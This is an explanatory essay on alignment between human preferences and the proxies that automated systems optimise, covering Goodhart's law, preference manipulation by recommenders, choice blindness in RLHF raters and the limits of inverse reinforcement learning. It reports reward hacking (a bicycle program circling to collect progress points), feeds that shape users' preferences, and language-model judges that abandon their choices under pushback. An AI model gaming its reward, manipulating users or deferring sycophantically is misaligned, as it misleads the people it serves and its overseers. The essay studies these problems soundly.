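# The gap between what people want and what automated systems optimise, and the risk that people adapt to the machines

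## What is the gap between what people want and what a system optimises?

Automated systems choose what people watch, which alerts reach their phones and how a chatbot answers their questions. The engineers who build these systems would mostly like to give people what they want, but a program needs a number it can compute, and nobody can express "what this person wants" as one. So the engineers pick something countable, such as clicks, minutes watched or approval ratings, and train the system to raise it. The gap is the difference between that number and what people want. It is a central concern of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The gap can narrow because the system comes to represent the person better or because the person comes to fit the system.

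A preference here means a person's ranking of some outcomes above others, whether or not the person can state it or act on it. Someone who wants to be asleep by eleven but is still scrolling at one prefers sleep, even though their behaviour contradicts that preference. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want. Clicks are a reasonable proxy because people often click on things they like.

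### How a system gets its objective

Researchers usually describe the system's task as a Markov decision process, a model of making choices in sequence. At each step the world is in some state, such as a viewer having just finished a cooking video late at night. The system takes an action, such as putting another cooking video at the top of the screen. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to what happened, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and people can have policies too. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write that total as the sum of R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) from t =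 0 to H − 1, where s is the state, a is the action and R is the reward. H is the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps that count.

The mathematics works the same way whatever R contains, so R can differ from what people want. In *#92*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Brian Christian, who writes about computer science for general readers, described Danish researchers who trained a program in the 1990s to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination. They realised that the program would hardly ever arrive by chance, so points for arrival alone would give it nothing to learn from. They therefore added points for progress towards the goal. After a long weekend of training, they found the program riding in circles as fast as it could. It earned points on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

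A recommender system, the program that orders a video or news feed, gets its reward from what its users do. Some recommenders predict how likely a user is to engage with each item and rank the items by that probability. Others use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. Carroll and colleagues note that these systems generally equate the reward at each step with engagement, such as a click. Christian said in 2021 that Facebook had moved its notifications from plain prediction to reinforcement learning. The old method sent whichever alert a person was most likely to tap, and people got tired of the alerts and switched them off. Reinforcement learning takes that loss into account, because a user who turns notifications off six alerts from now yields no more reward. This seems better for the user too, but it also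 makes the user's future behaviour part of what the system maximises.

Setting a chatbot's objective takes more steps. Developers first train a language model to predict text, but this alone does not make it helpful. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

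In an early success of the method, from 2017, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Most people cannot do a backflip or describe one in terms of torque and momentum, but they can recognise one. According to Christian, about 900 choices between pairs of short clips, roughly an hour's work, were enough to train the robot. He doubted that this would scale easily to questions such as which of two imagined newspaper front pages from 2030 shows the happier world. In any case, the chatbot's proxy is not very close to what its user wants, because it is a prediction of which of two pieces of text a rater, usually somebody else, would choose.

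### Goodhart's law

A proxy may closely track what people want until somebody optimises it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is more familiar as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). In the regressional case, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing the top-scoring option partly selects for errors that inflated its score. In the extremal case, strong optimisation finds options unlike those for which the proxy had seemed reliable, and weaker optimisation may have given no warning of the problem. In the causal case, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising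 the proxy does not raise the goal. Good articles may attract clicks, for example, but adding clicks does not improve an article. In the adversarial case, other people, such as headline writers, learn what the ranking rewards and supply it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often the discrepancy is extreme. Suppose that most videos draw clicks roughly in line with their worth, but a very few draw enormous numbers for some unrelated reason. A search through ten videos will rarely include one of these few, but a search through ten million may find little else at the top of the list. The paper calls it a weak Goodhart's law when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and a strong one when it harms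 the goal.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), however, optimisation tends to stay useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, so that superb videos are more common than extreme errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) defines the cases by the limit of E[G | M > m], the expected value of the goal among options whose proxy score M exceeds a threshold m, as m rises. With no Goodhart effect, this value rises to its maximum and the proxy stays informative. In the weak case it stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong case it falls to the minimum.

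A company cannot tell from these results which case applies to its own feed. Someone would have to measure the discrepancy, which requires measuring what people want by some means other than clicks. The definitions also treat the goal, G, as fixed. They describe a proxy drifting away from the goal, but not optimisation changing the goal itself. If that happens, the proxy and the goal might converge again because the person has changed.

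### From Wiener to Christian

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was already worried about this gap when the impressive learning machines were checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that learns to conduct a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wishes, the machine may win on points but sacrifice national survival. Similarly, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Speed makes this worse, because people may not understand what a machine is doing in time to stop it. Wiener concluded that they had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine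 is the one they desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

That advice assumes that people can state their purpose in full. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks they cannot. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his argument that no reward function can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, and that people do not even know what the right ones are. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence about them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that a truly intelligent machine would have too much common sense to pursue a goal to absurd lengths. She may be right, but her objection applies to Russell's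 scenarios about superintelligence. A feed that ranks videos by clicks can optimise the wrong quantity without being very intelligent. Russell also argued that click-maximising systems get more clicks by making their users more predictable, which raises the question of whether those users' behaviour is good evidence of what they want.

*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) brought the subject to a wide readership. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christian described a narrow version of the idea that people end up conforming to models. His example was the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. The car's software kept switching between classing her as a cyclist and as a pedestrian, and its training data, as far as he understood, contained no jaywalkers. He was haunted by the idea of a model with a poor view of the world that "forces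 the world to conform to that, rather than itself adapting". If cars that cannot recognise jaywalkers kill enough of them, people stop jaywalking and the model becomes correct. He thought economic models could work in a similar way when a society guides its decisions by profits or GDP per head.

Neither example involves a change in what people want. The pedestrians who no longer cross mid-street may still wish to. People's behaviour can fit a model while their preferences stay the same, so it takes further evidence to show that their preferences have changed too. Christian addresses wants more directly when he mentions an acquaintance with an alcohol addiction whose app had recorded how long they stared at pictures of alcohol. He sees a danger in being able to "optimise really well for this impoverished model of what people want".

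### Two ways for a mismatch to shrink

A hypothetical viewer uses a video service on ten evenings. On reflection, he would want to watch lectures on seven of them and short clips on three. But he comes home tired, and chooses lectures on three evenings and clips on seven. The service learns from his clicks, so it estimates that he wants lectures on three evenings, which is four fewer than he would want on reflection.

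If the service asks the viewer what he would like to have watched and uses his answer to correct its estimate to seven, the error falls to zero. The same happens if the service keeps offering clips without asking and, after a year of them, he no longer cares for lectures and would say on reflection that three is about right. In that case the error disappears because his preferences have changed to match the estimate, which has stayed the same.

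| | Lectures he wants | Lectures the service estimates | Lectures he clicks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The service learns better | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| The viewer comes to want clips | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Each moves half-way | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The number of clicks is three in every row. The company knows whether it has changed its own estimate, but it cannot tell from the clicks whether the estimate moved towards what the viewer wants or what he wants moved towards the estimate. The clicks can be written as c = w − p, where w is the number of lectures he wants and p is the number of evenings on which he gives in to tiredness. The log shows c = 3, which fits both w = 7 with p = 4 and w = 3 with p = 0. A longer log would only give a more precise value of c, leaving one equation with two unknowns.

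A company that checks its estimates of what a viewer wants against clicks will be misled, which is worse than remaining ignorant. The estimate will look perfect at the start, off by four evenings once the service has learned what the viewer wants, and perfect again if the viewer gives up on lectures.

If the service acts on its better estimate and puts lectures at the top of the screen, the viewer's clicks still do not settle what he wanted. If he clicks on seven lectures, he may have wanted them all along, he may have acquired the taste from seeing a screen full of them, or he may click on whatever comes first. An answer he gave before he first used the service would help, if somebody had kept it. A difference between that answer and a new one would show that he had changed, but not why. It would not show that he was worse off, since some people find out that they never much liked lectures.

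### Opaque, changing and open to influence

The example assumes that the viewer, on reflection, wants seven lectures. With a real viewer, that number is unknown. He might say nine if asked on a Sunday morning, because nine sounds better than seven, while his clicks on Tuesday night suggest he wants three. Neither the service nor the viewer himself fully knows what he wants.

His preferences also change without any influence from the service. He may take a more tiring job, or finish the course of study that made him want lectures in the first place. This internal preference change can make an estimate that was right in January wrong by June. Carroll and colleagues point out that most alignment methods nevertheless maximise a single static reward function. Christian makes a related complaint in the closing pages of his book, that the models typically assume the human "is an expert, not a pupil",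 somebody whose behaviour has already settled (the passage is reproduced in SuperSummary's study guide, *The Alignment Problem*).

The service may also have produced the new taste, by what it showed him night after night. That is an induced preference shift, a change in what a person wants that a system's actions cause. It needs separate treatment because the obvious remedies for the other difficulties do not fix it. Better questions can make a wish less opaque, and fresh data can reflect a viewer's change of job. But if the service caused him to want clips, both remedies will accurately show that he wants them.

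## Why can people not simply say what they want?

If clicks give a video service the wrong idea of what a viewer wants, the service could ask the viewer. Chatbot developers already do something like this when they pay people to say which of two answers is better. Asking works well if the person already has a preference and would report the same one however the question was asked. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found reasons to doubt that these conditions hold, although some of their best-known experiments support weaker conclusions than people usually draw from them.

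### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a sham consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

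In another of their studies, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent and was friendly in one interview and cold in the other. Most who saw the friendly version found his accent, looks and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that the accent and mannerisms had made them dislike the man, when in fact disliking him had made them find those traits irritating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by naming a plausible cause, not by observing the real one, so they are right only when the two happen to match.

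The two psychologists admitted they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies are not a fair sample of everyday decisions. The stockings study is also about reasons rather than wants. Since the pairs were identical, no shopper had a correct ranking to report. The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

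People do much better when researchers ask what they weighed up when choosing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to choose 100 times between two options, such as homes to rent, that varied on nine attributes. They fitted models to the choices to estimate the weight each participant gave each attribute, then compared these estimates with the weights the participant reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices described the weights less accurately than the participant did. About half of the participants in the homes studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

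The attributes in these studies were easy to see, whereas the shoppers would have had to notice an influence that made no sense to them. A viewer can therefore probably tell a service that he cares more about plot than camerawork, but probably not that he picked a film because it came last in the row.

### Answers that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave students pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94. Many students chose the safe bet but asked for a higher minimum price to sell the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and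 Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

No single ranking can produce both answers. Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. Her prices rank the long shot above the safe bet, which contradicts her choice. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the long shot's $16 prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. We cannot tell from the two answers which one is her real preference.

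Wording can have a similar effect when the task stays the same. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most respondents (72%) chose the certain option. A second group saw the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option when it was worded as 400 people dying. Because different people answered the two versions, the experiment shows that framing changed the group's choices but doesn't identify which individuals would have switched.

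Slovic came to call such answers constructed preferences, meaning that people put them together when asked or when choosing, so the form of the question helps to shape them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences in general work this way, and that people build them out of reasons and values. On this view, a system that records only the preference has recorded the result of those reasons and values on one occasion. Watching behaviour instead of asking would not avoid the problem, because the way a screen presents options shapes a choice as much as a questionnaire does.

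### Choice blindness

The experiments on bets and diseases changed the question, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues changed the answer in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials they handed over the rejected photograph instead, using a second card with the opposite face hidden behind the visible card (Lund University, *Choice Blindness summary*, 2011).

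According to UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence*, 120 students immediately noticed 13% of the swaps. Each student saw 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. Including swaps the students mentioned later, In-Mind's *It's your choice!* puts total detection at 26%, while *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* puts it at 30%. Some students justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

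How often people notice an altered choice varies a good deal with the material and with when researchers count detection. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports 40.5% detection among 88 people whose ratings the experimenters had altered. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people detected 19% of swaps in their eyewitness identifications immediately and 61% at some point.

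People may notice the swaps but keep quiet. Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out a fear of speaking up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with a camera that measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Their 41 participants chose between colour photographs and objected to 56% of the swaps. Once told about the trick, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass and rarely mistook an unswapped trial for a swap. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention. Most of those who never objected had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight of these ten had given reasons for them anyway.

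The evidence for silent noticing is weaker with faces, which the original study used. In a second experiment, 23 people later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, although their pupils again responded. In both experiments, people also saw eight swaps each and had five seconds to look at each picture before they spoke, which made detection easier than in 2005. Choice blindness is probably less common than the 13% figure suggests, but it still occurs.

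The dispute affects how we judge people's knowledge of their own minds, but it matters less for a system that asks for feedback, because someone who notices a mistake and politely explains why they like the wrong choice leaves the same record as someone who never noticed. Accepting the wrong choice may also have lasting effects. Johansson, Hall and others reported in 2014 that people's later choices shifted towards the faces they had been led to believe they had chosen.

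### Raters, human and artificial

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher at Cambridge, applied the trick to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of those choices, Wu showed them the rejected answer, labelled as their selection, and asked them to justify selecting it. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four. One worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

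The written justifications make the result less stark. In 42 cases the reasons matched the swapped answer on the screen, but in 69 they matched the worker's original answer. Another 71 were too vague to match either. Many workers evidently remembered something about their choice even though they did not object.

The 91% is not an error rate for training data either, because in ordinary work nobody swaps the answers, and the platform stores the worker's choice before anybody asks for a reason. The workers were also reading short texts on subjects that most of them had no stake in, and the justification page showed only one answer, whereas professional platforms often show both. The workers' low agreement with the labels already in the dataset is less publicised but more worrying for developers. They agreed only 56% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%.

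Developers might replace such workers with language models. Wu tested fifteen of them on 200 pairs of answers each, and calmly told each model that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. But the models could catch the false claim by rereading what they had written, which takes no insight into their own preferences. When Wu had them state a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 52%. Three other models also got significantly worse, while six remained nearly perfect.

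Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly named the model's choice, said the other answer was much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model switched 91% of the time. None of the fifteen models was among the most capable of early 2026, so stronger judges may switch less often. But a judge that is swayed this easily is a poor remedy for raters who are too reluctant to disagree.

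Wu then tested how much damage bad labels do by reversing a share of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and training reward models on the result. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. The reward margin measures how far apart the scores are. It is the average of r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), where r is the score, x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. A model can rank most pairs correctly while the gaps between its scores shrink, which leaves a weaker signal for training the chatbot.

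| Labels reversed | Fall in pairwise accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

In a small model, the reward margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and in a larger model when about 33% were. At 16%, accuracy dropped by only a point or two, which a developer could easily miss. Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged" in the abstract, which is fair at the lower error rates but not at 50%, where the small model did no better than chance. The larger model had 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while commercial reward models often have 7 to 70 billion. If the trend continues, those models should tolerate more bad labels.

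Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. Reversing half the labels left them with no information, so the picks were no better than random ones. The winning answer's score still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only that score would think the system was improving.

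### The same dilemma, asked again

People can give inconsistent answers even when nobody tricks them. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and expected years of life gained. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

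On average, people gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when different features favoured different patients. Someone who answered by tossing a coin, and was asked six to ten times, would depart from their most common answer about 34% to 38% of the time. The figure is below 50% because one answer usually comes up more often by chance. On the least stable dilemma, people were roughly half-way between perfect consistency and tossing coins.

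Keswani and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is not just random noise, because answers changed more when a dilemma was difficult for the person, when the person used more features and when they took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak support for that claim, because fixed values plus random errors would also make people less consistent when two options are close in value. AI researchers often model human choice this way, with a formula called Boltzmann rationality. For two options, it gives the probability of choosing A as 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B))), where U_A and U_B are the values the person places on the options and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If β(U_A − U_B) is 3, the person chooses A 95% of the time, and if it is 0.5, 62% of the time.

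Other results are harder to explain as slips. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was a modest −0.12. Nearly half of the participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or working out what mattered to them, and their choices look the same either way. A hospital that used their answers to guide an allocation system would want to ignore the effects of tiredness but keep the conclusions they had reached. The participants were lay people making imaginary decisions, so doctors with real patients might be more consistent.

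### When there is no ranking to report

Unstable answers can come from noise, from people constructing preferences as they answer, or from the absence of any ranking, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a person ranks A above B but sometimes answers wrongly, asking often enough will reveal the ranking. Repetition does not solve the problem of constructed preferences, because asking a question in the same form gives a more precise estimate of the answer that form produces. Lichtenstein and Slovic could not have learned which bet students really preferred by having ten thousand more students price the bets. Varying the form of the question at least shows that the answer depends on it.

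Some pairs of options may have no ranking, and philosophers call such preferences incomplete. Imagine somebody who cannot decide whether a kidney should go to a father of three who would gain eight years of life or to a childless woman who would gain fifteen. If they thought the two claims were exactly equal, one more month for the father should settle the matter, but it might well not. This person then ranks neither patient above the other, but does not consider their claims equal either. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford who has written about such hard choices, argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that the options stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she called being "on a par".

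Other philosophers reply that one option is better and the person does not know which, or that "better" is a vague word. Chang thinks that hard choices can remain even when somebody has all the relevant facts, and that people can then settle them by committing themselves to one option. If she is right, asking earlier would not have uncovered the answer in such cases, because there is no answer until the person commits.

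A reward function cannot leave two options unranked, because it gives each one a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention ranges as an alternative. If the father's claim is worth between 5 and 8 and the woman's between 4 and 9, the ranges still overlap after 0.1 is added to the father's, so the choice stays open. Ordinary comparison data would not show whether options are unranked or equal, because forced choices can split evenly in either case. The difference matters when a system chooses on somebody's behalf. The person loses nothing if the options are equal, but if they are unranked, the system has made a decision that the person might have wanted to make.

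### Strong and familiar preferences

Most of these experiments asked people about things they had never thought about and did not much care about, such as strangers' faces, invented diseases and a chatbot's remarks on Lucifer. Strong, familiar preferences, such as a vegetarian's objection to eating beef, are probably fairly stable, and some of the same studies support this. In the kidney study, participants departed from their usual answer only about 6% of the time on the dilemma with the most consistent answers. Participants in Grassi and colleagues' experiments were more likely to object to a swap when they had been confident in their choice. The people who chose homes and films knew quite well what they were weighing, although Morris and colleagues did not test whether they would weigh it the same way a month later.

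This reply covers much everyday feedback. People can usefully tell a service that they never want horror films, or an assistant that they want short answers. The viewer who wants to be asleep by eleven can say so, and his statement is better evidence than his clicks at midnight. The reply gives much less support to paying strangers to compare unfamiliar texts, polling the public on moral dilemmas, or asking anybody which imagined future they would prefer.

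It also helps least with the comparisons that training depends on most. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that a reward model scored closest, the reward signal almost disappeared. Reversing the labels on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Asking raters how confident they are, or giving them the same pair twice, would at least show a developer which labels came from close comparisons.

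## Can a system work out what people want by watching them?

Imagine a dieter who eats cake on eight of the ten evenings when there is some in the house. A system that watches her kitchen doesn't need to ask her questions, so it avoids the problems that wording and memory cause in people's answers. Economists have long inferred what people want from their choices, and they call the results revealed preferences. Computer scientists have turned the idea into inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from observed behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it.

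### Rewards that fit what somebody does

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem for somebody who always acts optimally, and found a test for whether a reward function fits that person's behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the test as follows. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

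(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, under the person's own policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the person keeps following their policy. The inequality therefore requires the person's own action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as good as those a would lead to.

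Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because every behaviour is then optimal. Ambiguity about the scale of the rewards is harmless, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Ambiguity from watching too few situations is more serious. If the dieter takes cake when the alternative is carrots, we still don't know how she ranks cake against ice cream. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can freely choose the situations needs only a small number of them to remove this ambiguity, provided the person acts optimally in every one.

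### Allowing for mistakes

Since people make mistakes, researchers usually assume Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, in which people choose better options with exponentially higher probability. For any number of options, the probability of choosing action a in state s is

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. As before, a higher β means fewer mistakes.

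To infer the dieter's preferences, a system runs the formula backwards. She eats cake on eight evenings out of ten, so e^(β(Q_cake − Q_refuse)) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, and β(Q_cake − Q_refuse) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The system infers that cake is worth 1.39 more to her than no cake if β is 1, and 0.69 more if β is 2. Cake has the higher value for every positive β, so the model treats the two evenings without cake as mistakes. If she is trying to give up cake, the mistakes are the other eight evenings. The model cannot represent this, because its random errors never make the worse of two options the more common choice.

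Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three models of choice that most of the field relies on: perfect optimality, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy. In the third, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation at the time. All three models assume that people do what is best for them, apart from some randomness. But psychologists have found many systematic errors, such as giving in to temptation at the same hour every night.

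### Any preference can fit any behaviour

A natural remedy is to have the system learn a person's errors along with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and weaknesses. The person's observed behaviour, or policy π, is the planner's output, so p(R) = π. The system is given only π and has to infer both p and R.

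They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the system assumes something about the planner.

To illustrate this with the dieter, suppose for simplicity that she now eats cake every evening when there is some. Here are four accounts of her, with made-up values for eating the cake and refusing it.

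| Account of the dieter | Value of eating | Value of refusing | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value | Buying more cake |
| Anti-rational, wants to avoid cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value | Removing the cake and making her other choices for her |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "eat cake if there is any" | Nothing, since she gains and loses nothing |
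| Lapse of will, wants to avoid cake | −1 | 0 | Adds 2 to whatever tempts her, then takes the higher value | Keeping cake out of the house and otherwise respecting her choices |

Every account predicts that the dieter eats the cake. The rational dieter eats it because she values eating at 1 and not eating at 0. The anti-rational dieter values eating at −1 and chooses it because it is the lower value. The dieter without preferences eats it without considering the values. The dieter with a lapse of will normally values eating at −1, but temptation raises this to 1, which is higher than 0. A helper who believed the rational account would fill the fridge with cake, while one who believed in the lapse of will would leave the cake in the shop.

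Watching her for longer would not settle which account is right. Suppose that she throws the remaining cake in the bin every morning. This looks like strong evidence for the lapse of will, but it also fits the other accounts. The rational dieter enjoys both eating cake at night and binning it in the morning, the anti-rational dieter dislikes both, and the dieter without preferences is following one more rule. Even an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, could not choose between the accounts from her behaviour, because they differ only on what is good for her.

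The problem doesn't affect a system that only predicts or imitates her, because all the accounts lead to the same predictions. It matters once the system acts on her behalf, and the possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this loss as regret, which is how much less reward a policy gets than the best possible policy would have. They apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. Without an assumption about the planner, the system cannot rule out that this reward function is hers.

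### Simple explanations

When many theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not exclude the anti-rational dieter, even though she seems contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Any pair that explains the dieter must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

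- a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward
- the same rewards with their signs reversed, with a planner that takes the lowest
- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that outputs her behaviour regardless

A short piece of code can turn a description of her behaviour into the rational, anti-rational or rule-following account. The true pair of reward function and planner also has a mirror image of about the same length, with both signs reversed. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore does little to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

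The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true pair has the shortest program. The last step is weaker, because it relies on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true pair's program is much longer than the shortest possible. They need this because the usual way to favour simplicity halves a pair's probability for every extra bit of program. If the true pair had the shortest program and an absurd one needed 20 bits more, the true pair would be about a million times more probable.

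They support the conjecture by arguing that a faithful account of human error needs a great deal of detail. In one experiment they cite, participants who thought of the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to include how large that effect is for each product and each person. It would also have to specify which behaviour counts as an error, because people's actions don't settle that. The conjecture is probably right, because the shortest program that reproduces the dieter's behaviour might well simulate her nerve cells and her upbringing without containing a separate list of her wants.

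### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

A system has to assume something about how people choose, and an approximately correct assumption may not give approximately correct preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. At about 0.5, the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

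A mistaken β in the noisy-rationality model changes the size of the gap between cake and no cake but not their ranking, as the calculation for the dieter suggests. A small error in the discount factor, however, can change which option ranks higher. Suppose the dieter can walk straight home, which is worth 5 to her, or go by way of the gym, where the effort is worth −900 to her and the benefits, one step later, are worth 1,000. If she discounts at 0.9, the gym is worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so she goes home. If she discounts at 0.91, it is worth 10, so she goes to the gym. A system that assumes 0.9 and observes her entering the gym will reject this reward function, although it is the true one, and look for another.

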